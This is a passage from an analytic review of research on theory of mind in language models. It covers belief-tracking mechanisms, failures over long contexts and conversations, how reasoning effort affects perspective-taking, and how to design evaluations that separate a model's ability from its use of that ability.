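Part of this machinery isn't specific to beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares three kinds of prompt, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In the first, Alice looks away while someone moves an object, so her belief about its location goes out of date. In the second, a photograph shows where the object used to be. The third is Python code, where `b = a.copy()` copies a list, so `b` keeps the old values when `a` changes, whereas `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too.

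The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on a paired prompt, and measured the effect on the answer:

effect = (s_alternative − s_correct after the swap) − (s_alternative − s_correct before the swap)

Here *s* is the model's raw score for an answer, before it converts scores into probabilities. If the correct answer leads by 3 before the swap and by 1 after it, the effect is −1 − (−3), or 2.

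Heads in layers 29 to 35 responded mainly to whether the belief still matched the world. Heads in layers 36 to 46 mainly retrieved the answer. When both the match and the answer changed, the sum of the two sets of effects correlated at 0.98 with the combined result. The heads that detected a mismatch were largely the same in all three kinds of prompt. Their effects correlated at 0.90 between belief and code prompts and at 0.76 between belief and photograph prompts.

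The signal from these heads also worked across different kinds of prompt. The researchers took the average difference in activity between outdated and current photographs and added it to prompts about beliefs. This moved the model towards the alternative answer by 23.2 points of raw score, compared with 20.9 for the difference taken from beliefs. Transfer was weaker in other directions. On photograph prompts, the signal from beliefs had 68% of the effect of the photographs' own signal, and the signal from code had 23%. Changing the mismatch signal also shifted the later heads' attention between the object's old and current locations, so the signal seems to direct their attention.

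A model can therefore answer a question about Alice's false belief partly with a general method for handling outdated copies. This resembles the dispute over the director task, in which a camera could replace the director. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether models also use processes specific to beliefs. Their comparison could also serve as a control for long texts. If a model loses track of old photographs as quickly as old beliefs, its problem is not specific to other people's perspectives.

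### Where the lookup might fail

Both teams used short prompts, so we can only infer how these mechanisms behave in a long text. The best clues come from work on simpler lookups. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave nine models lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie. With 20 pairs, labels for position worked well at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from nearby positions.

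The models compensated with two other methods. One finds Ann through the word "pie", and the other uses a direct pointer to Ann that the model created earlier. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formula for the score of each item *i* in the list:

score(i) = w₁ × N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ × [i = word match] + w₃ × [i = pointer target]

N is a bell curve centred on the position *p*, and its width σ is greatest for middle positions. Each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise, and the weights come from data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the probabilities that Gemma-2-2B, a small model, gave the possible answers. A precise position label alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every item as equally likely.

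The researchers then put neutral sentences between the items. With 10,000 tokens of this padding, position information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first item. The word match also weakened.

If lookups of beliefs depend on similar labels, they could fail in different ways depending on what makes the context long. With 20 people coming and going, a model might attribute to Carla what the person mentioned next to her knows. Thousands of tokens of filler might make the labels of people who appeared early harder to tell apart. Repeated changes would bind several states to the same person and object, and a label for order of appearance doesn't indicate which state the person still believes.

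Models might have trouble tracking who said what across many turns. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes models that keep information about the current and previous entities in separate "slots", including when the user and the assistant take turns describing them. But the researchers found no lasting slot for "the user" or "the assistant", so a model would need some other way to recover who mentioned something 40 turns ago.

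### Stories with more and more moves

The steepest drop in belief tracking appears in *LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 23 models on long written procedures. In one task, the model reads a story in which people and objects move between rooms, then answers a question about where someone believes an object is. It has to work through the story one step at a time, writing down where the person and the object are, whether the person can see the object, and what the person now believes. There are 100 stories at each of three levels, and a response counts as correct only if every step is right. The table gives the percentage of correct responses by approximate length.

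| Model | 500 tokens written | 2,000 tokens written | 8,000 tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 77 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92 | 71 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 76 | 59 | 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87 | 45 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 0 | 0 |

The inputs were short, averaging 2,000 tokens at the easiest level and 4,100 at the hardest. Harder levels had more events to track and required the model to write more. GPT-4o scored 91.3% at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a test of recalling facts from long texts, but it failed every belief-tracking story when the input and output totaled about 12,000 tokens.

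Some decline is inevitable when one mistake spoils the whole response. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *n* steps right with probability *p* to the power *n*. Gemini scored 92% at the easiest level. At a constant error rate, it should score about 72% at the middle level and 27% at the hardest, close to its actual scores. GPT-4o's middle score predicts about 36% at the hardest level, but it scored zero, so its steps must have become less reliable. Ye and colleagues found the same drop in reliability in a separate test, where models did worse on later parts of the procedure even when all the earlier parts had been filled in correctly.

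GPT-4o's errors rarely came from perspective-taking. In 19 of the 20 errors the researchers examined, the model had drawn wrong conclusions from distant parts of the text about how people or objects had moved. It seldom misjudged whether someone could see an object in the same room. Its scores also fell from 98% to 77% and then 34% on a task that involved no beliefs, following a route through a list of cities.

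These models are about two years old, and newer ones may do much better. The prompt also tells models to state the person's belief at every step, so LongProc measures whether they can track beliefs over a long context, not whether they use them unprompted.

### Conversations that people leave and rejoin

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023), an older test, is closer to the group chat. It contains 256 conversations in which people come and go. In one, Kailey gets a coffee while Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. Models read either the part around Kailey's absence, about 14 turns of 22 words each, or the full conversation. They then have to say what breed Kailey thinks the dog is, who knows the answer, and whether each person has the information.

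Every model did noticeably worse with the full conversation. Even with the short version, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning answered all the questions about a fact correctly at most 26.6% of the time, compared with 87.5% for people. When models had to list who knew something, they more often included people who didn't know than left out people who did, as one would expect if the errors were egocentric. But the full conversation has more tokens, turns, topics and departures, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one of them, and all the questions are explicit.

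Models can also err in the opposite direction from egocentrism, by crediting someone with less knowledge than they have. *ABACUS* (2026) describes a FANToM conversation in which Josiah arrives after the others have discussed the need to keep working on one's biases. Later, Emma repeats the point in front of him. A Kimi model answered that Josiah didn't know it because he had missed the first discussion. To correct this kind of error, *ABACUS* splits the conversation into episodes and gives each one two scores between 0 and 1, for how much of the answer it contains and for whether Josiah had access to it. Multiplying the scores gives 0.683 × 0.038 = 0.026 for the first episode and 0.672 × 0.869 = 0.584 for the last. The highest product is above the threshold of 0.55, so the method's answer is that Josiah knows.

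The number of belief changes can matter even in a short conversation. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tested six models on ten-turn dialogues in which someone changes their mind. For example, Alex assumes a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns it needs 24 hours' notice. Each question had four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

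| Question | Average of six models | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Alex believe now? | 63.9% | 71.3% | 57.9% |
| When did his belief change? | 67.5% | 76.1% | 47.2% |
| What did he believe before? | 27.7% | 40.9% | 12.1% |

Llama-3.1-8B's 12.1% is well below chance, so something systematically drew it to wrong answers. It was probably the new belief, which is one of the options in the published example. This matters for people like Priya, who still hold the old belief because they missed the update. But another model wrote the dialogues, models also checked the questions, and Nguyen and colleagues have no human scores for comparison, so some of the earlier beliefs may have been hard to recover from the text. The set also has questions about false beliefs, on which the models averaged 44.7%.

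### Secrets that outlast the conversation

The role-play experiments give no sign that a longer conversation helps a model keep a secret by making it forget the hidden fact. After some scenes, Zhang inserted up to four neutral exchanges before asking the character about the hidden event. In the four models tested, net use of the hidden fact was still between 51 and 71 points after four exchanges, depending on why the character didn't know it. For speech in a language the character didn't understand, net use rose by 15.6 points.

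One possible reason for the rise is that the hidden fact stayed salient while the limits on the character's knowledge became less so. Another is that this kind of leak had the most room to grow. In the main test, which had no delay, the same four models scored 47 points on it and 68 to 72 on the other kinds. Four exchanges is a short conversation, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen after 50.

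### What two people have established together

People build up common ground gradually, as one person mentions something and the other shows that they have understood. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, tested whether vision-language models can follow this process. They used 128 recorded dialogues in which one person guides another along a route and each has their own map. The two maps differ in places, so a landmark may be missing from one of them or have a different name.

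For each of 13,077 references to a landmark, the model had to determine whether both people had the same one in mind. They did in 72.1% of cases. In 26.0% this was not yet settled, and in 1.8% they had misunderstood each other. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B when it received both maps along with the dialogue.

| | Dialogue only | Dialogue and both maps |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that the two agreed | 59.0% | 82.2% |
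| Recognised that they did not (yet) agree | 67.7% | 51.8% |
| Answered "yes" | 51.5% | 72.7% |

With the maps, the model said "yes" about as often as it should have, but often when the correct answer was "no". Its accuracy on pending cases fell by 16.8 points. If a landmark was on both maps, the model tended to treat it as already established between the two people. Written descriptions of the maps had the same effect, while blank or shuffled maps made the model answer "no" most of the time. The effect therefore came from the maps' content, not from the presence of an image.

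This is a kind of egocentric error. The model can see both maps, so it knows what the two people *could* be talking about, and it treats that as something they have already agreed on. The error was largest early on. At the first mention of a landmark, the model said "yes" 55% of the time, when the right figure was 33%. By the ninth mention, it said "yes" slightly too rarely. The error therefore shrank with more dialogue about the same landmark, which we would not expect if performance simply declined with length. But only four of the five models tested said "yes" more often with the maps, while Qwen3-VL-4B did the reverse. The models also had to answer in a single word, without reasoning.

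*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2026) likewise found no meaningful change in the number of errors as a dialogue progressed, though the number differed greatly between models. Models read six dialogues, averaging about 190 utterances each, between a director with an incomplete map and a searcher inside a building. After every utterance, the models recorded what each person believed and what each thought the other believed. The researchers used a model to compare these records with those of people who had watched video from the searcher's camera. Claude Sonnet 4 produced up to 745 discrepancies in one dialogue, many of them plausible beliefs with no basis in what had happened. These counts are rough, because only 73% to 88% of the discrepancies the judging model reported for the AI models in one dialogue were real.

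In *Mind or Message?* (2026), each AI agent in a conversation said what its partner believed about the agent's own priorities. These answers matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. The paper concludes that the agents follow the shared transcript and don't model each other's private states. However, the answers also matched the agents' own true top priority 68.8% of the time, and the difference between the two match rates was not statistically significant. Some agents may have been reporting their own priorities as if the partner knew them.

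### The missing comparison

To find out whether context length affects a model's use of an inference, a study would have to ask explicit and applied questions about the same facts at several lengths. No published study appears to do this, because tests with long inputs generally leave out social interpretation and theory-of-mind tests generally use short inputs, as a comparison of earlier tests in *LongSocialBench* (2026) shows.

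A few studies have part of the design. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) had 41 models complete either "John believes the book is in the..." or "John looks for the book in the..." after the same story, but its 192 passages were all short. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) covers long dialogues, asking models to list the instructions they have been given and separately grading whether they follow them. This also compares stating information with using it, but the information is the model's own instructions rather than what someone else knows.

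A general decline with length can't fill this gap. Suppose a model gets 95% of explicit questions and 60% of applied ones right in a short chat, a gap of 35 points. In a long chat, its average over both kinds falls from 77.5% to 57.5%. That 20-point drop is compatible with very different results:

| Long chat | Explicit | Applied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall equally | 75% | 40% | 35 points |
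| Mostly use suffers | 90% | 25% | 65 points |
| Mostly ability suffers | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

In the last case the gap nearly closes, because the model can no longer work out what Priya knows even when asked.

A long context may hurt performance on applied questions more than on direct ones. "Does Priya know about Thursday?" contains the words a model needs to find the relevant messages, whereas "write Priya a reminder" doesn't mention what she knows. But length doesn't always hurt. In *HugAgent* (2025), models inferred a person's beliefs from that person's earlier answers, and using all of the answers raised accuracy by 5.2 points, although no single comparison was statistically significant. Using all of the answers helped little in predicting how those beliefs would change.

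Cutting the context down to the relevant passages isn't a safe substitute either. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) compared answers based on a full conversation history with answers based only on the evidence for each question. GPT-5.6-terra did at least as well with the evidence alone on all six types of question, and Claude Opus 5.5 did on five. On the sixth type, questions about something the user had asked the model to forget, Opus scored 90.0% with the full history and 76.7% with the evidence alone. For Priya, the equivalent would be an excerpt that includes the new meeting date but leaves out the message saying she had left.

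## Perspective-taking with little or much reasoning

A model can ignore another person's view even in a two-sentence story. Extra reasoning removed most of these errors in a few models, changed little in most others, and made results worse in some. A more consistent benefit might be expected, because people also make more egocentric errors when they have to hurry. The results are hard to compare, partly because researchers limit reasoning in several ways.

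### Five ways to limit reasoning

| Method | What it does | What else may happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | The model answers without a reasoning trace | It may still reason in the answer itself |
| Lower effort setting | The model has a smaller allowance for reasoning | The trace may hardly get shorter |
| Token cap with a forced answer | The trace stops at a set length and the model must answer | The model may have to answer mid-thought |
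| Limit on the whole reply | The reply stops at a set length | The model may never reach an answer |
| Smaller model | Each token gets less computation | The model also knows less and has weaker skills |

Capping a model's reasoning and then forcing it to answer most closely resembles the deadlines used in experiments on people. A limit on the whole reply can instead cut the model off before it has given any answer.

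The effort setting is less reliable than its name suggests. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, gave two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, six kinds of problem at low, medium and high effort. The problems included arithmetic, syllogisms and judgments about causes, but none required theory of mind. Earlier work had found that models write longer traces on problems that take people longer to solve, and Hu and Wang wanted to know whether effort changes this match. For each task they calculated:

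r = correlation between log(tokens in the trace) and log(human response time)

The match hardly changed. On a transformed scale, the average correlation was 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. But the effort setting also made little difference to the length of the traces, and almost none on arithmetic. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting works as an upper limit, so it has no effect on a model that stops before reaching it. This makes their main result less informative, because a setting that barely changes the amount of reasoning can't be used to test whether more reasoning matters. Their statistical tests of whether effort affects the match were also inconclusive. For perspective-taking, the study is mainly a warning that when high effort has no effect, the model may have reasoned about as much as before.

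Testing a smaller model is a poor way to find out how a model behaves when it reasons little. In Zhang's role-play scenes, net use of speech in a language the character didn't know was 13.9 points for the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) and 82.7 points for the 9-billion model. In the Gemma-4 family, it rose similarly, from 12.8 points for the smallest model to 69.7 for the 12-billion model. The small models may have scored lower only because they were worse at translating the secret or passing it on.

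### Nested beliefs

The strongest claim that reasoning can hurt performance comes from Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*. They compared five reasoning models with four non-reasoning ones, all now more than a year old, on three sets of theory-of-mind questions. When paired with non-reasoning models from the same family, the reasoning models did better in every pair on ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental state, and worse in every pair on ToMATO, which covers conversations. On Hi-ToM, they did worse in three of the five pairs.

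In one Hi-ToM story, five people enter a bathroom and leave one at a time, and some of them move a green pepper to another container before leaving. An order-0 question asks where the pepper really is. Order 1 asks where someone thinks it is, order 2 asks where one person thinks another thinks it is, and so on up to order 4. The pepper question has 15 answer options. The table shows accuracy in three of the pairings.

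| Model | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning) | 97.9% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 98.8% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 29.2% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 84.6% | 66.7% | 52.9% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 85.0% | 67.9% | 42.1% | 24.6% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 97.1% | 62.9% | 54.6% | 37.9% | 40.4% |
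| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 100% | 77.5% | 60.0% | 57.9% | 44.6% |

The order-1 questions are the closest to the director task because they ask what one person believes. The reasoning models did better on these in all five pairings, by 1 to 22 points. They did worse only when beliefs were nested inside other beliefs. All the questions are also explicit.

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 were trained differently, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Gong and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning within single models. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on Hi-ToM at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. On ToMATO and ToMBench, the setting made almost no difference.

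One experiment capped the reasoning of open models by inserting the marker that ends it after a set number of tokens, which forced the model to answer. With a cap of 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on Hi-ToM, compared with 48.1% without the cap and 55.8% with reasoning off. The best cap differed between models and between sets of questions, and choosing it after seeing the scores overstates the method's benefit. On ToMATO, Qwen3-32B's best score with a cap was 72.8%, above its score without one (71.4%) but below its score with reasoning off (73.2%).

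A moderate amount of reasoning also helped models that normally do none. Gong and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, the latter with its built-in reasoning off, to think step by step. DeepSeek-V3's Hi-ToM score rose from 66.5% to 72.3%, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 52.5% to 64.7%. The starting scores are 3 and 6 points lower than the same models' scores in the main comparison, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

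Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation makes models worse at theory of mind. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM cluster in replies of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, while its correct answers are shorter. This pattern alone is weak evidence, because harder questions could produce both longer replies and more errors. The experiments with effort settings and caps are better evidence, but they may be flawed.

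### Wrong answers or missing ones

Gong and colleagues limited the whole reply to 2,048 tokens by default, wherever they could set a limit. English text averages roughly four to five characters per token, so the limit is about 8,200 to 10,200 characters. DeepSeek-R1's errors cluster at almost exactly this length, and many of them may be replies that reached the limit before giving an answer. Gong and colleagues don't explain how they scored such replies in either the description of the set-up or the appendix on reply length.

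If a share *t* of the replies is cut off and counts as wrong, the measured score is:

measured accuracy = (1 − t) × accuracy of finished replies

If 70.6% of Qwen3-8B's finished replies were correct without the cap, the same as its score with the cap, then 32% of its replies would have to be cut off to bring its score down to 48.1%. For o3, a cut-off rate 17 points higher at the highest effort than at the lowest would be enough to explain the difference in its scores, if the limit applied to o3 and included its hidden reasoning.

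Several other results fit this explanation. Qwen3-32B did best on Hi-ToM with a cap of 2,000 tokens, which is only 48 fewer than the default limit, so it removes very little reasoning, but it guarantees an answer. In another experiment, a program counted how often a model wrote "wait", a word models often use before rechecking their work, and prompted the model to answer when it was about to write the word a third time. This raised R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's Hi-ToM score from 57.1% to 70.1%, and Qwen3-8B's from 48.1% to 55.7%, about the same as with reasoning off. These gains may also have come from making the models answer.

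Removing the answer options also helped the reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B with reasoning off fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. Gong and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning models search for a justification for one of the options instead of following the story. But checking 15 options also uses tokens, so a model may be more likely to finish within its token limit when the options are removed.

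Cut-off replies probably don't explain all the errors. Gong and colleagues read the reasoning behind wrong answers and found mistakes such as updating someone's belief after they had left the room, or assuming that another person knows what the model knows. They don't report how common each mistake was. On ToMATO, DeepSeek-R1's errors were less concentrated in long replies, but it still scored 3 points below DeepSeek-V3.

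Zhang's role-play study shows that results can depend heavily on how cut-off replies are scored. With reasoning on, models could write up to 6,144 tokens, or 10,240 in one case. Qwen3.5-9B still reached the limit before answering on 97% of prompts, so Zhang excluded it. Three other models failed to finish about 8% to 10% of their replies, but Zhang found that counting these as leaks or as non-leaks changed the combined results by at most 4 points. If Zhang had kept Qwen3.5-9B and counted its blank replies as non-leaks, reasoning would have seemed to eliminate almost all its leaks. On Hi-ToM, the same blanks would count as wrong answers, so reasoning would seem to reduce accuracy sharply.

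### Fewer egocentric errors, more of the opposite kind

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) take a more favourable view of reasoning in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They gave psychological tests to four reasoning models and also tested one of them, Claude, with its reasoning turned off. Claude got every question right on the standard false-belief tests in both modes. On true-or-false questions about a longer story, it scored 100% with reasoning and 92% without.

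The difference was larger on 14 new questions based on small changes to familiar tests. Claude's published scores on these average 71% with reasoning and 50% without. In one question, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, Claude corrected its answer, pointing out that Jake had packed the box himself, and received half credit.

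De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models more reliably find solutions they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind. Claude's correction fits this conclusion, although the question "why?" may also have hinted that the answer was wrong. The experiment is small and compares the two modes in only one model.

Reasoning did not help with some of the changes. In one question, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while he is out, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, where Adu should see it when he returns. All the models got this wrong. In its reasoning, Claude called the question a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. This is the opposite of an egocentric error, because Claude credited Adu with less knowledge than he would have.

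The same kind of error appears in a larger set of results. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores from a 2025 paper led by Hyunwoo Kim, who also led the FANToM study. Some are from ParaphrasedToMi, a set of reworded stories about objects that people move. In the false-belief questions, someone is wrong about where the object is, and in the true-belief questions they are right. The last column shows how often a model correctly answered every question about who had a piece of information in a FANToM conversation.

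| Model and effort | False belief | True belief | Average of the two | FANToM: who has the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% | 11.8% |
| o3-mini, medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% | 19.6% |
| o3-mini, high | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% | 33.3% |
| o1, low | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| o1, medium | 96.0% | 45.5% | 70.8% | 58.8% |
| o1, high | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |

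With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became nearly perfect at recognising false beliefs. But it also made more mistakes about people who knew where the object was, so its average score did not change. A test with only false beliefs, such as SimpleToM, would have missed these mistakes and shown a large improvement.

More reasoning doesn't always involve this trade-off. o1 improved on true beliefs and stayed about the same on false ones. Both models also improved on FANToM, where a full score requires recognising both who has the information and who doesn't. A general tendency to say people don't know things could not produce that improvement. These results conflict with the idea that long reasoning usually harms theory of mind, although FANToM's conversations rarely require the deeply nested beliefs that caused trouble in Hi-ToM.

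### The same models on applied tasks

All the comparisons with Hi-ToM, ParaphrasedToMi and FANToM use explicit questions. Far fewer studies have varied the amount of reasoning on tasks where a model must use another person's view unprompted. The table shows the main results for individual models. Higher is better for SimpleToM. The role-play figures measure net use of the hidden fact, so lower is better.

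| Task | Model and change | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM, behaviour | o1, default to high effort | 58.8% | 60.2% |
| SimpleToM, judgment | o1, default to high effort | 32.5% | 33.3% |
| Role-play, unknown language | Claude Sonnet 5.5, low to high effort | 26 points | 3 points |
| Role-play, unheard speech | Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off to on | 73 points | 18 points |
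| Role-play, unknown language | GLM-4.7-Flash, reasoning off to on | 63 points | 89 points |

The changes in o1's scores are within the margin of error, which Gu and colleagues put at about 3 points per score. At its default setting, o1 answered 98.6% of the awareness questions correctly, so it could work out what the characters knew. More reasoning effort didn't help, perhaps because o1 reasoned for longer without considering the character's knowledge, or because the higher setting didn't make it reason much longer.

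Claude Sonnet 5.5's improvement is large, with a 95% confidence interval of 18 to 28 points. Characters who did speak the language still passed on the information every time, so the improvement didn't come from saying less. With reasoning on, Qwen3.8-27B also leaked less of what its characters couldn't hear, and it passed on what they could hear in 100% of replies, up from 61%.

Most other models barely changed. Across the seven open models that Zhang tested with reasoning on and off, net use of speech in an unknown language rose by an average of 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Net use of unheard speech fell by an average of 8.5 points. Qwen3.8-27B accounts for 7.9 of those points (its drop of 55 divided by seven), so the other six models improved by less than 1 point on average.

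With reasoning on, GLM-4.7-Flash became much worse at keeping its characters from using information in speech they couldn't understand. With reasoning off, it had always answered that they understood such speech, so reasoning may have given it more chances to act on this mistake. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in one trace it wrote that two people were gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand" and then had the character reveal where the wallet was.

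The director task has no comparison of this kind. Zhang and colleagues write in the abstract of their August study that reasoning "rescues several models", but they appear to mean the two-step prompt, which asks what the director can see before asking for a move. In the appendix, they describe the improvement from this prompt as a recovery through chain-of-thought, or written reasoning. The prompt makes a model write more before it moves a block, but it also determines what the model writes about, so it can't show what the model would do with the same amount of free reasoning. In the October study by Guo and colleagues, every model reasoned at medium effort. Reasoning may explain much of gpt-5.5's improvement between the two studies, but the pictures and prompts also changed.

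### Steady correction or a missing thought

If models start from their own view and adjust, their egocentric errors should fall as they reason more and then level off. o3-mini's false-belief errors followed this pattern, from 37.5% at low reasoning effort to 9.5% at medium and 0.5% at high. Its true-belief errors don't fit this account. When the other person knows where the object is, the model's own view is already correct, so a model that adjusts too little should do well however long it reasons. But o3-mini's errors on these questions rose from 34.5% to 71.5%.

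The anchoring account could explain this if o3-mini sometimes started from a stereotype of such stories, in which someone always misses the move. Epley and colleagues allow for other starting points when people judge someone unlike themselves. But if the starting point can change with the amount of reasoning, the account no longer predicts the direction of the errors.

Gong and colleagues' results are not a good test of the account either, because they measured only whether answers were right. If shorter reasoning really improves accuracy, that seems to contradict anchoring. But an egocentric error on Hi-ToM is one particular wrong answer, the object's real location. A model that stops early could choose that location more often and still be more accurate overall because it makes fewer mistakes of other kinds.

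The role-play results are also ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B have results at only two settings each, which can't show whether their errors would fall gradually or suddenly. But the benefit of reasoning does vary greatly between models. Reasoning substantially helped only one of the seven open models, and it should have helped more of them if it automatically moved models away from their own view.

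An alternative is that reasoning helps when it leads a model to consider what the other person knows, and otherwise does little. Accuracy would then depend on three quantities:

accuracy = c × u + (1 − c) × b

Here *c* is the share of replies in which the model considers the other person's view, *u* is its accuracy when it does, and *b* is its accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose *u* is 90% and *b* is 10%. If more reasoning raises *c* from 20% to 50% and then 80%, average accuracy rises from 26% to 50% and then 74%. This looks as if the model is steadily correcting its answers, although in each reply it either considers the other person's view or doesn't. If the extra reasoning is all about something else, *c* and average accuracy stay the same.

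Two comparisons support this alternative. GPT-4o improved far more on SimpleToM when the instruction to think step by step also mentioned what each person was aware of. In the role-play study, having models first list what the character could perceive cut leaks by 65% on average, while ordinary reasoning hardly reduced them in most models. Models can write before answering with either method, but only the list has to be about the character. The comparison isn't exact because the two experiments used different sets of models and questions.

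Models sometimes consider the other person's view and still fail to act on it. GLM-4.7-Flash mentioned that its character didn't understand the language and still revealed the secret, and Qwen3.8-27B often stated what the director could see and then chose the hidden block. In the formula, these failures lower *u*, and longer reasoning doesn't necessarily raise it. Claude Sonnet 5.5's improvement could come from either quantity. At high effort, it may think of the character's limits more often, or it may respect them more reliably once it has thought of them, and its leak rates alone can't show which.

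## Designing an evaluation that separates ability from use

When a model reports another person's view correctly but then acts on its own view, an unused ability is only one possible explanation. Psychologists have the same problem with infants and animals, and they address it by distinguishing competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. Firestone (2020) applies this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Babies, for example, stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they expect unsupported objects to fall. They may drop their toys only because they can't control their hands well.

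Some failures reflect a lack of ability. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but that could be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since he didn't learn grammar even when he didn't need to speak, it became safer to conclude that he lacked the ability to.

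Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, use "task demands" for obstacles that are separate from the ability being tested. Turning an arithmetic problem into a word problem adds the demand of reading, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. They gave 13 open models the same problems in more and less demanding formats. In one comparison, a model either had to write the answer or only had to give it a higher probability than the alternatives. The more demanding formats generally lowered scores, and in three of the four areas tested they lowered small models' scores significantly more than large models'. Failure is therefore weaker evidence of a missing ability in a small model than in a large one.

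Task demands can distort the explicit-to-applied gap in either direction. Applied questions make extra demands, which widen the gap. Explicit questions require the model to understand language about seeing and knowing, which can narrow it. Hu and Frank found that the probabilities models assigned to sentences separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones better than the models did when asked which sentence was more grammatical. A model might likewise take someone's view into account and still answer badly when asked about it.

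Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, point out that models can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. Trickier versions of a test can expose such shortcuts, but they also add other demands. Several models that understood a story about a mislabelled bag of popcorn failed when the bag was transparent, and people also did worse after changes of this kind in a later experiment. Hu and colleagues recommend listing a test's extra demands, adding control conditions for them, and testing people on the same items instead of assuming they would get everything right.

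They also distinguish between matching people's behaviour and matching the computations behind it. To measure use, it is enough to test behaviour. A model uses another person's perspective if its actions depend on what that person knows, even if the mechanism is as general as the one Sahin and colleagues found for outdated photographs and lists.

The evaluation should test actions as well as predictions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken because they don't test whether models adapt to new partners. They call predicting what others will do "literal" theory of mind, and responding sensibly to that behaviour "functional" theory of mind. Someone playing rock, paper, scissors against a person who always plays rock might predict the next rock and still not play paper. Riemer and colleagues found that many open models predicted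 well but struggled to adapt, even to partners with very simple strategies. By their definition, asking whether Mary will pay for the mouldy crisps tests only literal theory of mind. A failure to adapt is also ambiguous, because a model may use its prediction but be bad at choosing the best response.

### When the claim can't be wrong

The claim that a model has an ability but didn't use it becomes unfalsifiable if every success counts as evidence of the ability and every failure as a failure to use it. This risk grows with the number of attempts a model gets. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of four similar, elementary problems. It concludes that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, because they almost always solve at least one problem in a family when they get 16 attempts, four at each problem. That standard would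 be far too weak for the director task, because a model choosing among three blocks at random would be right at least once in 16 attempts 99.8% of the time. Many of the paper's problems, such as listing the colours of letters in a neon sign, are much harder to guess.

To test the claim that a model can infer another's perspective but doesn't use it, researchers have to decide in advance how reliably the model must answer the explicit question, which obstacle might be hiding the ability, and how much the model's actions should improve once they remove that obstacle. If the improvement doesn't appear, they should give up that explanation instead of looking for other obstacles indefinitely.

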